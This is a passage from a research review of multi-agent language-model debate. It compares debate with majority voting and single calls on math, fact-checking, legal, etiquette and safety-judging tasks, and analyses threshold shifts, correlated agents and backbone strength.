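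The rate of correct answers that a majority vote misses matters more if it counts only answers that appear after an agent has read another's argument. But when a correct answer follows four wrong ones, the model may just have succeeded on a fifth attempt. To find out what reading adds, Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, gave a version of Qwen3-4B four candidate solutions to a contest problem and asked for an answer. For comparison, the same model solved the problem again without seeing any candidates. The experiment tested the effect of a single reading and did not include a debate.

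| Correct candidates among the four | After reading them | Fresh attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When every candidate was wrong, the model still found the right answer 15.5% of the time, but it would have done better without seeing the candidates, so this result doesn't show that wrong arguments combined into a right one. After reading the candidates it wrote about 1,700 tokens, compared with 8,300 for a fresh attempt. On one of the two contests, 84.5% of its wrong answers repeated one it had been shown, while wrong answers from fresh attempts matched the same candidates 37.1% of the time by coincidence. Solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, so a long prompt may do as much harm as a misleading argument.

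The result rests on about 20 problems where the two conditions differed, and the candidates were cut off at their first answer. Its percentages also can't be compared directly with the new-correctness rates, which come from other questions and several rounds. Still, it means we can't presume that the discussion contributed to a newly correct answer. Batra and colleagues give a reason to expect few discoveries of this kind, which is that agents in a debate often change their answers by adopting one already proposed. When they interrupted Qwen3.5-9B agents that were about to change their answers in a debate, 65.4% already gave the new answer before writing any reasoning of their own, compared with 22.3% of agents reconsidering alone.

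A model can still combine parts of wrong candidates into a correct answer. Farmanfarmaian built problems whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each supplied by a different wrong candidate. The model solved 76.7% of these after reading the full candidates, and none when it saw only their answers or no candidates. A natural example comes from recursive self-aggregation, which repeatedly has a model write new solutions after reading small groups of earlier ones. The problem asks for the sum of the divisors of 9! that end in 1 (they are 1, 21 and 81, so the answer is 103). The same Qwen model combined correct steps from several flawed attempts into a solution whose structure appeared in none of them.

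That method scored 73.2% on one contest and 47.6% on another, while majority voting with the same generation budget scored 68.3% and 35.0%. The method resembles a round-robin debate in which each agent reads output from only some of the others. Its lead is the best sign here that exchange between agents can beat voting on hard problems, though the scores don't show how much of that lead comes from combining partial work and how much from picking out good solutions.

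In the strictest sense, debate exceeds the underlying model's capability only if it produces an answer that no amount of sampling would have produced. Recovered answers don't qualify, because an agent gave them before the debate began. Newly correct answers could, but they occurred on at most two questions in 300 in any of the MMLU-Redux runs. Even those probably don't qualify, since four failed attempts are weak evidence that a few hundred would also fail. On a question with four options, random guessing picks the correct letter a quarter of the time, so repeated sampling could always produce it. Debate could still produce reasoning that sampling would not, but the new-correctness rate does not measure reasoning.

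## Three copies of GPT-5.5 judging the same evidence

Zhao and colleagues used agents that differed only because of random sampling or small changes to their weights. Ji instead gave three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat different roles and had them judge whether evidence supports a claim. Debate can add little on this task because all three agents read the same evidence and none can search for more.

### The roles and the voting rule

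The skeptic looks for contradictions and gaps. The advocate accepts paraphrases and direct inferences, and rejects a claim mainly when the evidence clearly contradicts it or is missing. The domain expert checks that the evidence covers every entity, quantity and relation in the claim. Each agent gives a verdict, a confidence score and its reasons, then reads the others' arguments and may change its verdict, so a debate takes six calls, two per agent.

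A fixed rule combines the final verdicts. If two agents agree that the claim is supported, or that it is unsupported, their verdict stands. The skeptic can veto only when there is no such majority, for example when one agent accepts, one rejects and one abstains. If there is still no verdict, the panel abstains, which counts as an error.

Ji used 1,950 claims in six sets. VitaminC and WiCE contain claims based on Wikipedia, SciFact contains scientific claims, and RAGTruth and HaluEval test whether a judge notices statements that a language model has made up. For the sixth set, Composed, Ji joined WiCE claims in groups of four and counted the result as supported only if all four parts were. Half the claims in each set are supported, so guessing scores 50%. Ji ran every debate in all six speaking orders.

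### An unequal comparison

The table shows accuracy in per cent for a single judge and for the panel.

| Benchmark | Single judge (GPT-5 mini) | Panel (GPT-5.5 Chat) | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 76.8 | 85.3 | +8.5 | +4.5 to +12.4 |
| Composed | 48.5 | 50.5 | +2.0 | +0.8 to +3.5 |
| RAGTruth | 63.8 | 65.8 | +2.0 | −0.2 to +4.2 |
| HaluEval | 82.4 | 82.9 | +0.5 | −1.9 to +2.9 |
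| WiCE | 82.8 | 80.9 | −2.0 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| SciFact | 81.3 | 76.9 | −4.4 | −6.9 to −2.0 |

Two gains and one loss are statistically reliable, and the other three results are inconclusive. The gain on Composed matters little because both systems rejected nearly everything and scored about as well as random guessing. The panel accepted only 3.8% of the supported claims in that set, and the single judge accepted 0.2%.

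The main flaw is that the single judge was GPT-5 mini while the panel used GPT-5.5 Chat, so the table doesn't separate the effect of debating from the effect of changing the model. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge on three of the benchmarks, the panel went from 8.5 points ahead to 1.3 points behind on VitaminC, and from 2 points ahead to 2.3 behind on RAGTruth. On WiCE it was about two points behind in both comparisons. The accuracy levels are inconsistent between the two comparisons (the panel's implied score on WiCE is about 81% in one and 71% in the other), so only the difference within each comparison is usable.

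The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-5.5 judges better with debate than alone. It does show that six calls to GPT-5.5 can do worse than one call to GPT-5 mini, as they did on SciFact. Ji's observations of what happens inside the panel are also still valid, because they don't depend on the single judge.

### New evidence or a moved threshold

A judge's accuracy can change because it gets better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, perhaps by noticing a relevant sentence, or because it demands more or less support before accepting a claim. Suppose a claim puts the cost of a bridge at $4 million and the evidence says "just under $4 million". Arguing over whether that is close enough may change the panel's threshold for accepting claims, but it gives the agents no new information about the bridge.

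*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows a threshold moving while the evidence stays fixed. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation came with an account of earlier checks, and the experimenters varied how detailed that account was. The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors throughout, but as the account grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations rejected by the most susceptible model rose from 58% to 96%.

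Signal detection theory separates the two effects. Let H be the share of supported claims that a judge accepts and F the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. Its ability to tell them apart, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of zero. A more lenient threshold raises both H and F and leaves d′ unchanged. Because Ji's sets are balanced, accuracy is the average of the shares of supported and unsupported claims judged correctly, so both shares and d′ can be worked out from the published figures. The table goes from the single judge to the panel, and leaves out Composed because d′ is unreliable when a judge accepts almost nothing.

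| Benchmark | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 58.4% → 76.4% | 95.2% → 94.2% | 1.88 → 2.29 |
| RAGTruth | 83.7% → 76.9% | 43.9% → 54.7% | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| HaluEval | 84.1% → 86.5% | 80.7% → 79.3% | 1.87 → 1.92 |
| WiCE | 87.5% → 79.5% | 78.1% → 82.3% | 1.93 → 1.75 |
| SciFact | 70.0% → 62.9% | 92.6% → 90.9% | 1.97 → 1.66 |

Ji interprets these shifts as mostly recalibration, meaning a change in the threshold for accepting a claim. The RAGTruth results fit that interpretation almost perfectly. The panel was stricter than the single judge but hardly any better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, and it did better because the single judge had been accepting too many claims. The panel was also stricter on WiCE, but there the added strictness eliminated more correct acceptances than wrong ones.

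A lower threshold explains the VitaminC results less well. The panel accepted 76.4% of the supported claims and rejected 94% of the unsupported ones. If GPT-5 mini had only lowered its threshold enough to accept as many supported claims, it would have rejected about 88% of the unsupported ones. The panel therefore discriminated better, but a better model would produce the same pattern without any debate, and the gain disappeared when the panel was compared with the reasoning model. On SciFact the panel did worse on both kinds of claim, which a change in threshold can't explain. Abstentions might explain it, since they count as errors for both kinds.

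### What the second round adds

The arguments themselves give more direct evidence. Ji measured how far each second-round argument was from everything in the first round, using a model that maps similar texts to nearby points. On a scale where zero means no new content, the median distance was 0.068, and only one argument in twenty exceeded 0.347. Each agent's second-round arguments were also closer to what the other agents had written (0.088) than to its own first argument (0.145).

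An argument can be useful even when the distance is small, because a single date or a "not" can settle a case while barely changing the measured meaning of a paragraph. But in a sample of 3,000 arguments, those with more new content were, if anything, right slightly less often.

Speaking order also affected the panel's verdicts, although changing it adds no evidence. The panel leaned towards rejection when the skeptic spoke first and towards acceptance when the advocate did. Accuracy on SciFact ranged from 73.2% to 81.2%, with the best order almost matching the single judge. On the other benchmarks, accuracy varied by at most four points.

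A separate test on WiCE favours the exchange. The panel scored 83.6% when agents could read the earlier round and 78.8% when they couldn't. No other test in the study compares the same model with and without the exchange. But the main WiCE runs averaged 80.9%, between those two figures, so part of the gap may be variation between runs.

The agents' confidence would have been little help in choosing between them. An agent's confidence after the debate had a correlation of only 0.10 with whether it was right, but 0.69 with its confidence before the debate. Verdicts given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, less often than those given with 60% to 70% confidence.

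### A comparison with one model on both sides

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) includes the same-model control that Ji lacks, though for a different kind of panel. It tests Qwen3.5-9B on 300 real claims, each with fact-checkers' notes mixed with notes on other claims. An advocate and a challenger quote passages for or against the claim, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then decides what each quotation establishes, without knowing how its proposer interpreted it. The program derives a verdict from the quotations that pass, or abstains. No role revises an answer, so this is not a round-robin debate.

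| Method | Right out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| Majority vote of five | 196 | 18,678 |
| Panel with roles | 164 | 17,244 |
| One judge, overruled when the panel reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |

For a similar budget, the panel alone got 32 fewer claims right than the vote, again mostly because of the threshold. When the panel reached a verdict, it was right 78% of the time, slightly more often than the single judge (75%). But it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the single judge got right. Using the panel only to overrule the judge removed that loss and did about as well as voting.

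A larger model had the same problem. Qwen3.5-27B, judging alone, got 156 claims right. When it decided, it was right 81% of the time, more often than the 9B model, but it answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, against the smaller model's 93. One claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence without naming the men, and only the smaller model accepted the claim. A better backbone can therefore raise d′ and still lower the score if its threshold doesn't suit the task. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the prompt on the 9B model, though, so a prompt written for the larger one might reverse the ranking.

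### Counting correlated agents

The number of effective voters, which Batra and colleagues calculated for three agents, can be worked out for a panel of any size. Score each agent 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. If n agents' scores have the same variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average of m independent agents has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voters,

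m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Three agents with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 3/2.2, or about 1.4, independent agents. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

Ji reports the correlation between each pair of roles. The last column applies the formula to their average.

| Benchmark | Skeptic and advocate | Skeptic and expert | Advocate and expert | Effective voters |
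|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 1.07 |
| HaluEval | 0.790 | 0.853 | 0.925 | 1.11 |
| RAGTruth | 0.521 | 0.766 | 0.762 | 1.27 |
| VitaminC | 0.527 | 0.733 | 0.671 | 1.31 |
| SciFact | 0.375 | 0.532 | 0.888 | 1.37 |
| WiCE | 0.288 | 0.405 | 0.927 | 1.44 |

A shared threshold can produce such correlations by itself. On Composed, agents that reject nearly every claim are all wrong on the supported claims and all right on the others, even if their reasons differ.

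On WiCE and SciFact, the skeptic adds some variety, but the voting rule discards much of it. The advocate and the domain expert are nearly always right or wrong together, and when they agree, they outvote the skeptic before its veto can apply.

The effective number describes an average, and a majority vote behaves a little differently. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, a study of stock-trading advice from language models, derives the accuracy of a three-way vote when each voter is right with probability p:

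p(p + ρ(1 − p))(3 − 2p + ρ(2p − 1)) / (1 + ρ).

If each copy is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6) and the correlation between copies is 0.6, the majority vote is right 60.5% of the time. Independent voters would reach 64.8%, so the correlation removes nearly all the benefit of voting. The formula assumes a particular distribution of easy and hard questions, because pairwise correlations alone don't determine how often a majority is right.

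Even without debate, multiple AI judgments often carry only about as much information as one or two independent ones. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked each of seven models to judge the same answers ten times. On a balanced set, each model's ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families amounted to about 2.2 independent votes, and asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.9.

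### Errors that no prompt removed

Ji also tested whether better instructions would help. A language model analyzed the panel's mistakes and wrote seven alternative sets of role prompts. On 120 new claims, 20 from each benchmark, the original panel got 64 right and the best alternative got 71. The original panel had abstained on all seven of the additional claims, so the new prompts again moved the threshold for abstaining. The improvement was not statistically significant after correction for the number of alternatives, although there was a similar gain of five points on a second set of 120 claims.

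The best version got 71 claims right, and all eight versions got the other 49 wrong, so no vote among the versions could have got more than 71 right.

Ji attributes these errors to the shared model, the shared evidence and the fixed voting rule. Of the 49 errors, 40 were supported claims that the panel rejected, out of only 60 supported claims in the test, which suggests that the threshold is a large part of the problem. That proportion may not carry over to the full benchmarks. The original panel scored 53.3% on these 120 claims but averaged 73.7% over the six benchmarks in the main experiment, a gap too large to be chance. A different voting rule could have recovered some of the 40 if one agent accepted them and the other two rejected them.

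## Legal reasoning with weaker and stronger backbones

Ji's three agents all ran on one model, so that experiment can't show how the effect of debate changes with the backbone. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the same legal debates on four backbones. Debate made the weakest less accurate, beat a majority vote by six to eight points with the next two, and did slightly worse than the vote with the strongest. Other studies broadly agree that a better backbone makes debate more accurate, but not that it increases the improvement from debate.

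### Debates about the Japanese Civil Code

Each question pairs a legal statement with one or more articles of the Japanese Civil Code, and the task is to decide whether the articles support the statement. For example, Article 9 allows legal acts by an adult under guardianship to be cancelled, except for purchases of daily necessities. The statement is that the guardian may cancel such a purchase, so the right answer is no. The 264 questions come from three years of COLIEE, a competition in processing legal text. Guessing would score about 50%.

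The debate is a round-robin among three copies of one model with different personas. An attorney tries to prove that the articles support the statement, a lawyer tries to prove that they don't, and a judge weighs the arguments. The judge has no power to decide alone. Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of settling the matter:

- *Consensus*: the agents say at each turn whether they agree, and the debate continues until all three do. If they reach the turn limit first, two of the three are enough.
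- *Voting*: the agents discuss the question for a fixed number of rounds, such as three, and then each ranks the possible answers.

The single-agent baselines were a plain question, a prompt with six solved examples, and a prompt that follows the lawyers' IRAC scheme (issue, rule, application, conclusion). Another baseline took a majority vote over three samples. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three years. The last column compares the better of the two debates with the majority vote.

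| Backbone | One plain call | Majority vote | Debate to consensus | Debate, then vote | Gain over majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 83.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 | +6.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 84.8 | +7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 90.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 | −1.4 |

The debate's final accuracy and its gain over the backbone follow different patterns here. Llama's best debate finished about 20 points below the others, so a better backbone than Llama clearly helped. But the three Qwen models finished almost level, with 234, 233 and 233 correct answers out of 264, even though Qwen3-32B started about eight points ahead of the other two.

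Size doesn't explain where debate starts to help, since Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B have about the same number of parameters. (Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, which may be why it did no better alone than Qwen3-8B.) Nguyen and colleagues propose a minimum level of competence, below which agents endorse one another's mistakes. This is plausible, but only one model fell below the proposed level, and it was the only one from a different family.

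One failed debate illustrates the proposed mechanism. Article 136 lets a party waive the benefit of a deadline, but the waiver may not harm the other side. The statement under debate was that the benefit cannot be waived when doing so would harm the other side. The official answer is no, because the article limits the effect of a waiver but doesn't forbid the waiver itself. The first agent took the statement for a paraphrase of the article, and the other two agreed immediately.

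Discussion also led agents to abandon correct answers. In another case, all three agents correctly accepted that a creditor who holds land as a pledge pays the land's management costs "unless the contract provides otherwise". In the second round, one objected that the article doesn't contain those words, and all three switched to the wrong answer. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy tended to fall as rounds increased from one to five, and to rise modestly as agents increased from two to five.

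### How much of the legal gain comes from debate

The paper's two examples of successful debates are weak evidence that exchanging arguments helps. In one, a single agent overlooked an exception in Article 102 in all three runs, while the agents in the debate found it. In the other, a single agent considered only one of two articles that had to be read together. But in both debates, the first agent gave the right answer before any other agent had written anything. The persona or the prompt may have helped, or the agent may have been lucky. The study has no baseline in which agents with the same personas vote without discussion, which would have separated these possibilities from the effect of debate.

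The majority vote is also a weak baseline. Its three samples used a temperature of 0.1, so they were probably nearly identical. With Llama and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vote scored the same as a single IRAC prompt. Debate also used far more compute than the vote, since three agents debating for three rounds produce nine messages before voting. Debate still failed to beat the vote with Qwen3-32B, and by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule for unequal budgets, that result is more informative than the gains for the two smaller Qwen models.

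Debate answered 15 more questions correctly with Qwen3-8B and 21 more with Qwen3-30B-A3B, but four fewer with Qwen3-32B and 12 fewer with Llama. These figures slightly favor debate because the better debate rule was chosen after seeing the results. The scores may also come from single runs. The paper gives standard deviations over three runs, but 21 of the 24 yearly debate scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers, which would be very unlikely if they were averages of three runs. If the scores do come from single runs, a difference of four questions means little, though Llama's loss of 25 questions under the consensus rule is harder to dismiss.

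### A second legal test, and a stronger judge

Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, report different results on legal questions. They tested four backbones on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, including MMLU and CUAD, which asks whether a contract contains a given type of clause. The agents answered in turn, each reading the earlier messages, for up to five rounds. The table shows average accuracy over five runs with five agents. Ordinary debates stopped after any round in which more than half the agents agreed.

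| Backbone | MMLU: one call | MMLU: debate | MMLU: debate with judge | Contracts: one call | Contracts: debate | Contracts: debate with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 55.0 | 60.0 | 68.4 | 64.8 | 65.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.4 | 72.8 | 73.2 | 68.8 | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 79.8 |

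On MMLU, debates with the best backbone scored 31 points higher than debates with the weakest, but debate without a judge added five points to the weakest backbone's score and nothing to the best's. On contracts, debate lowered accuracy by three to four points for every backbone except the weakest, whose accuracy barely changed. This is nearly the opposite of the Civil Code results, where the weakest backbone lost the most. The debate prompt limited each message to five sentences, and each contract question came with five passages, so the limit may have hurt accuracy more on contracts than on MMLU.

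The judge in the table is always GPT-5-mini. It scores the arguments only if the agents disagree after the first round. It rates each argument on eight criteria, such as evidence and logic, and averages the scores of the arguments for each answer. If the same answer has the highest average both before and after the agents revise their arguments, that answer wins; otherwise the program uses the majority answer.

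Adding GPT-5-mini as the judge helped Phi-4-mini by far the most, raising its accuracy in MMLU debates from 60.0% to 68.4%. The extra ability came from the judge, which answers 90.8% of these questions correctly on its own, so the gain isn't evidence that Phi-4-mini can exceed its own limits. One model filled every role only when GPT-5-mini judged copies of itself, and there the judge added 0.2 points on MMLU and nothing on contracts.

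Bilgin and colleagues also propose a new rule for ending a debate, based on *stance entropy*. If pᵢ is the share of agents giving answer i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is zero when everyone agrees and largest when the agents spread evenly over all the options. The debate stops once H falls below Hmax(1 − e^(−0.14n)), where Hmax is the largest possible entropy and n is the number of agents. With four options, Hmax is 2. Three agents then have a threshold of 0.69, and since a two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.92, only unanimity ends the debate. Seven agents have a threshold of 1.25, so a four-to-three split (0.99) is enough but a split of three, two and two (1.56) is not. The rule often saved tokens on multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was usually within about two points of the majority rule's, a small difference compared with those between backbones.

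### Strong teams on logic puzzles

The controlled study by Wu and colleagues used puzzles in which each player is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents must work out each player's role from the players' statements. Three copies of GPT-5-nano scored higher after debate than three copies of GPT-4.1-mini at every level of difficulty. The study's regression also suggests that stronger teams gain less from debate. If a team's average, highest and lowest starting scores (the share of roles correct) are all ten points higher, the regression predicts a final score only about eight points higher. This is only weak evidence about backbones, because random error in the starting scores would also shrink that figure and much of the variation is between puzzles.

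Debate raised individual agents' rate of complete solutions from 35% to 77% on four-player puzzles and from 23% to 45% on eight-player puzzles, much larger gains than in the legal tests. However, most of the teams mixed models of different ability, so a weak agent could improve by copying a strong one. The gains were also smaller on the harder puzzles, where the agents started lower and so had more room to improve, but still needed the ability to do so.

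Stronger models were better at correcting a shared mistake. When an agent began a round in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended it with the right answer 34.4% of the time, GPT-5-mini 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its teams, only 3.6%. A stronger backbone can therefore make debate more useful, even if it leaves fewer mistakes to correct.

### A partner who is always right

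An older experiment, *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023), looked at how much a weak model can be helped or harmed by what it reads. It introduced CIPHER, a form of debate in which agents exchange lists of numbers instead of words. At each step, the model passes on an average of the numerical representations of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking one token, so the receiving model gets some information about the alternatives.

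One experiment paired LLaMA2-7B and the larger LLaMA2-70B with artificial partners on GSM8K to estimate the limits of such debates. One partner always gave the true answer. The others wrote gibberish or gave the answer to a different problem. These bad partners lowered the small model's accuracy but did little harm to the large model's. So the small model was poor at ignoring worthless messages, which fits what happened to Llama-3.1-8B in the Civil Code debates.

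The partner with the true answers sets a rather artificial upper limit, because a model that copied everything it read would score 100% with that partner and fail with the others. A high score with that partner would show that a model accepts correct answers, but not that it recognises them or could have produced them by debating its own copies.

Pham and colleagues also ran ordinary debates in words between two copies of a model. Across five benchmarks, LLaMA2-70B's average accuracy was 59.5% with one call, 60.7% with a vote over five answers and 61.7% with debate. The older LLaMA-65B averaged 44.9%, 47.3% and 47.0%. Debate was about 15 points more accurate with the better backbone, but it improved on a single call by about two points with both models.

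### Wider comparisons

*ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of different backbones for judging. It combined 25 open models with 15 evaluation methods, and each combination decided which of two responses followed an instruction better. The debate methods, modelled partly on ChatEval, ran for one or two rounds. Averaged over all the models, the two-round debate agreed with human verdicts 62.3% of the time, compared with 66.2% for a simple prompt asking for the better response. With the most suitable model for each dataset, the figures were 84.1% and 84.8%, so debate did little harm with the best backbones but still didn't improve on the simple prompt.

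Other methods helped, and tended to help weaker models more. The best alternative to the simple prompt improved Mistral-7B by 9.4 points and Llama-3.1-405B by 3.2. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy with the simple prompt and the largest improvement was −0.455. These figures use the best of 14 alternatives, selected separately for each model and dataset after the results were known, which exaggerates the gains. They also describe elaborate prompting in general, and debate was among the least accurate of the 15 methods, so the correlation doesn't establish a general rule about debate.

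*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a law, although for work with tools rather than judging. It compares single agents with four kinds of team on tasks such as web research, financial analysis and software repair, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total budget of steps as the single agent. One kind of team, which the paper calls decentralised, is a round-robin debate.

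Better models scored higher on average with every kind of team. But Kim and colleagues estimate that additional agents start to do harm once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task, because the cost of coordination then exceeds what is left to gain. The results for debate show both the pattern and its limits:

| Task | One agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
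| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 33.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |

Debate helped on both tasks where a single agent scored below 45%. Above that line, it badly hurt planning but slightly helped office tasks, where a single agent already scored 62.9%. The effect also depends on whether the work can be divided. Several agents can research different parts of a company's finances at once, but crafting an object in Minecraft is a short sequence of steps that gains nothing from being split up. The paper's statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so 45% is not a reliable threshold for legal questions, and Qwen3-8B was far above it and still gained from debate.

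### Whether stronger models already debate internally

Debate may add less to strong models because they already do something similar when they reason. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) proposes that models trained to reason at length simulate a conversation between several perspectives within one chain of thought. In its experiments, rewarding a base model only for correct answers made this behaviour more common. Models first trained on conversational reasoning also improved faster than models trained on monologues. If one chain of thought already contains objections and replies, a debate between copies of the model might mostly repeat them.

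Neither finding measures what an external debate adds, so the link to the shrinking gain is an inference. It is consistent with the result for GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model that gained almost nothing from debate on MMLU. But debate also added little for GPT-4, an earlier model without reasoning training, whose debates scored within about a point of a majority vote in Choi and colleagues' experiments. The Civil Code results don't settle the matter either, because Qwen3 models can reason at length or answer directly, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report which mode they used.

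A simpler explanation is that a better model leaves fewer errors to correct. GPT-5-mini got only 9.2% of the MMLU questions wrong, so debate could have raised its accuracy by at most 9.2 percentage points. But if this were the whole explanation, debate should remove a similar share of the errors with every backbone. On the Civil Code, debate removed a third of the majority vote's errors with Qwen3-8B and two fifths with Qwen3-30B-A3B, but with Qwen3-32B it increased them from 27 to 31.

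Strong agents may also agree too soon for a debate to develop. With three GPT-5-mini agents on MMLU, requiring unanimity instead of a majority increased the average output from 1,369 tokens to only 1,388, so all three must nearly always have agreed by the time a majority formed. With Phi-4-mini, the same change increased output from 1,393 to 1,670 tokens. Agents that agree quickly can still beat a single call, as Qwen2.5-7B's did by 2.6 points. In these debates, agents who spoke later in the first round had already read what the earlier ones said.

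One could test the idea of internal debate directly by measuring the gain from external debate in the same model with long reasoning switched on and off. The two modes would have to be about equally accurate on the questions used. Otherwise, a smaller gain with reasoning on might again only mean that there were fewer errors left to correct.

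## Small models in debate against one larger model

Debate among small models is worth the extra calls only if it comes close to a larger model's single answer at a lower cost. Two studies report that it does, although in one the larger model helps decide the answers.

### Etiquette in 75 countries

Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, had small models decide whether behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a given country. Each of the roughly 2,600 stories comes with a rule of etiquette. The answer is yes, no, or "neither" if the rule doesn't apply to the story. The debaters are two different models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

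1. Each debater answers and explains its answer in a sentence or two.
2. Each comments on the other's answer.
3. Each reads both answers and both comments, and gives a final answer.
4. If the final answers differ, a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, reads the exchange and decides.

In one story set in Taiwan, Emily stays seated at dinner while her friend's parents eat standing up, but the rule is about punctuality. Both debaters first answered "no", though one said in its explanation that the rule was irrelevant. The other agreed, and both changed to the correct answer, "neither".

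Seven models make 21 possible pairs. According to the paper, both models in 19 of those pairs were more accurate after debating than in a single call. The average relative gain was 7.05%, or about 4.7 percentage points. The table shows where the rest of the improvement came from.

| Stage | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Small model, one call | 67.0 |
| Small model after reconsidering alone | 68.9 |
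| Small model after the exchange | 71.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B settles disagreements | 76.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B alone, one call | 79.2 |

Two of the 21 pairs exceeded the larger model's 79.2%, both scoring 79.7%. In a variant where each debater could reflect on its own answer instead of commenting on the other's, two pairs again exceeded 79.2%, and the better one scored 80.4%. Letting Gemma-2-27B reconsider its own answers raised its score to 80.1%.

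The larger model could account for about half of the total improvement. Choosing at random between the debaters' final answers would give 71.7% on average, so Gemma-2-27B added 4.6 of the 9.3 points. Gemma-2-27B is told in its prompt not to judge independently, but the prompt also includes the story and the rule, so the model could still work out the answer itself. Testing a small model in the same role would have shown how much Gemma-2-27B's size mattered.

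The other half came before the larger model was involved, and one debater matched that model without its help. SeaLLM-3, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 79.5% after debating Exaone-3. Gemma-2-27B's decisions then lowered the pair's result to 77.6%. However, the 79.5% was the best of 42 debater scores, so luck probably contributed.

Reconsidering alone accounts for 1.9 of the debaters' 4.7 points. There were only nine pairs in which both debaters did better than they had by reconsidering alone. Ki and colleagues also report that the share of stories on which both debaters were right rose from 29.5% to 63.7%, but this exaggerates the effect because the starting figure is too low. The two models' single-call accuracies averaged 66.4% and 67.5%, and at least one was right on 81.9% of the stories, so both must have been right on 66.4 + 67.5 − 81.9 = 52%.

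The debates probably didn't save compute either. Six calls to models of about 8 billion parameters involve about 48 billion parameters, compared with 27 billion for one call to the larger model. If compute is proportional to size, the debate uses nearly twice as much, not counting any used to settle disagreements. A user who can already use Gemma-2-27B as a judge would usually do better to ask it directly. However, size is an imperfect guide to ability, since Llama-3-70B alone scored 74.1%, less than the average debate.

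### A safety judge made of small models

In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using the same small model in every role. Their system judges whether a chatbot's response to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its safety training) is harmful. It first filters out obvious refusals, removes irrelevant text and picks five aspects of safety that suit the case. A critic then argues that the response is unsafe, a defender answers, and after up to three rounds a judge gives a risk score from 1 to 10.

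The test set contains 11,100 human-labelled responses. With Qwen3-14B in all roles, the debate system's agreement with the labels was 0.733, measured by kappa. GPT-4o, judging alone with the same scoring guide, reached 0.759. At mid-2025 prices, the debate cost 46% as much per response as GPT-4o.

The effect of the number of rounds is better evidence for debate than the comparison with GPT-4o:

| Qwen3-14B | Kappa | Cost per 10,000 responses |
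|---|---|---|
| No debate | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| One round | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| Three rounds | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| Five rounds | 0.722 | $4.66 |

Debate can substitute for a larger model here. The full system running on Qwen3-4B reached 0.644, better than Qwen3-14B without debate, though it cost about twice as much.

These gains are much larger than those in most tests of debating judges. But Lin and colleagues did not compare the debate with a majority vote, though three judgments without debate would have cost slightly less than a three-round debate. They also gave GPT-4o only one call. The result therefore shows that a small model with a good procedure can nearly match a larger one without it, but it does not show whether the larger model would also gain from that procedure.

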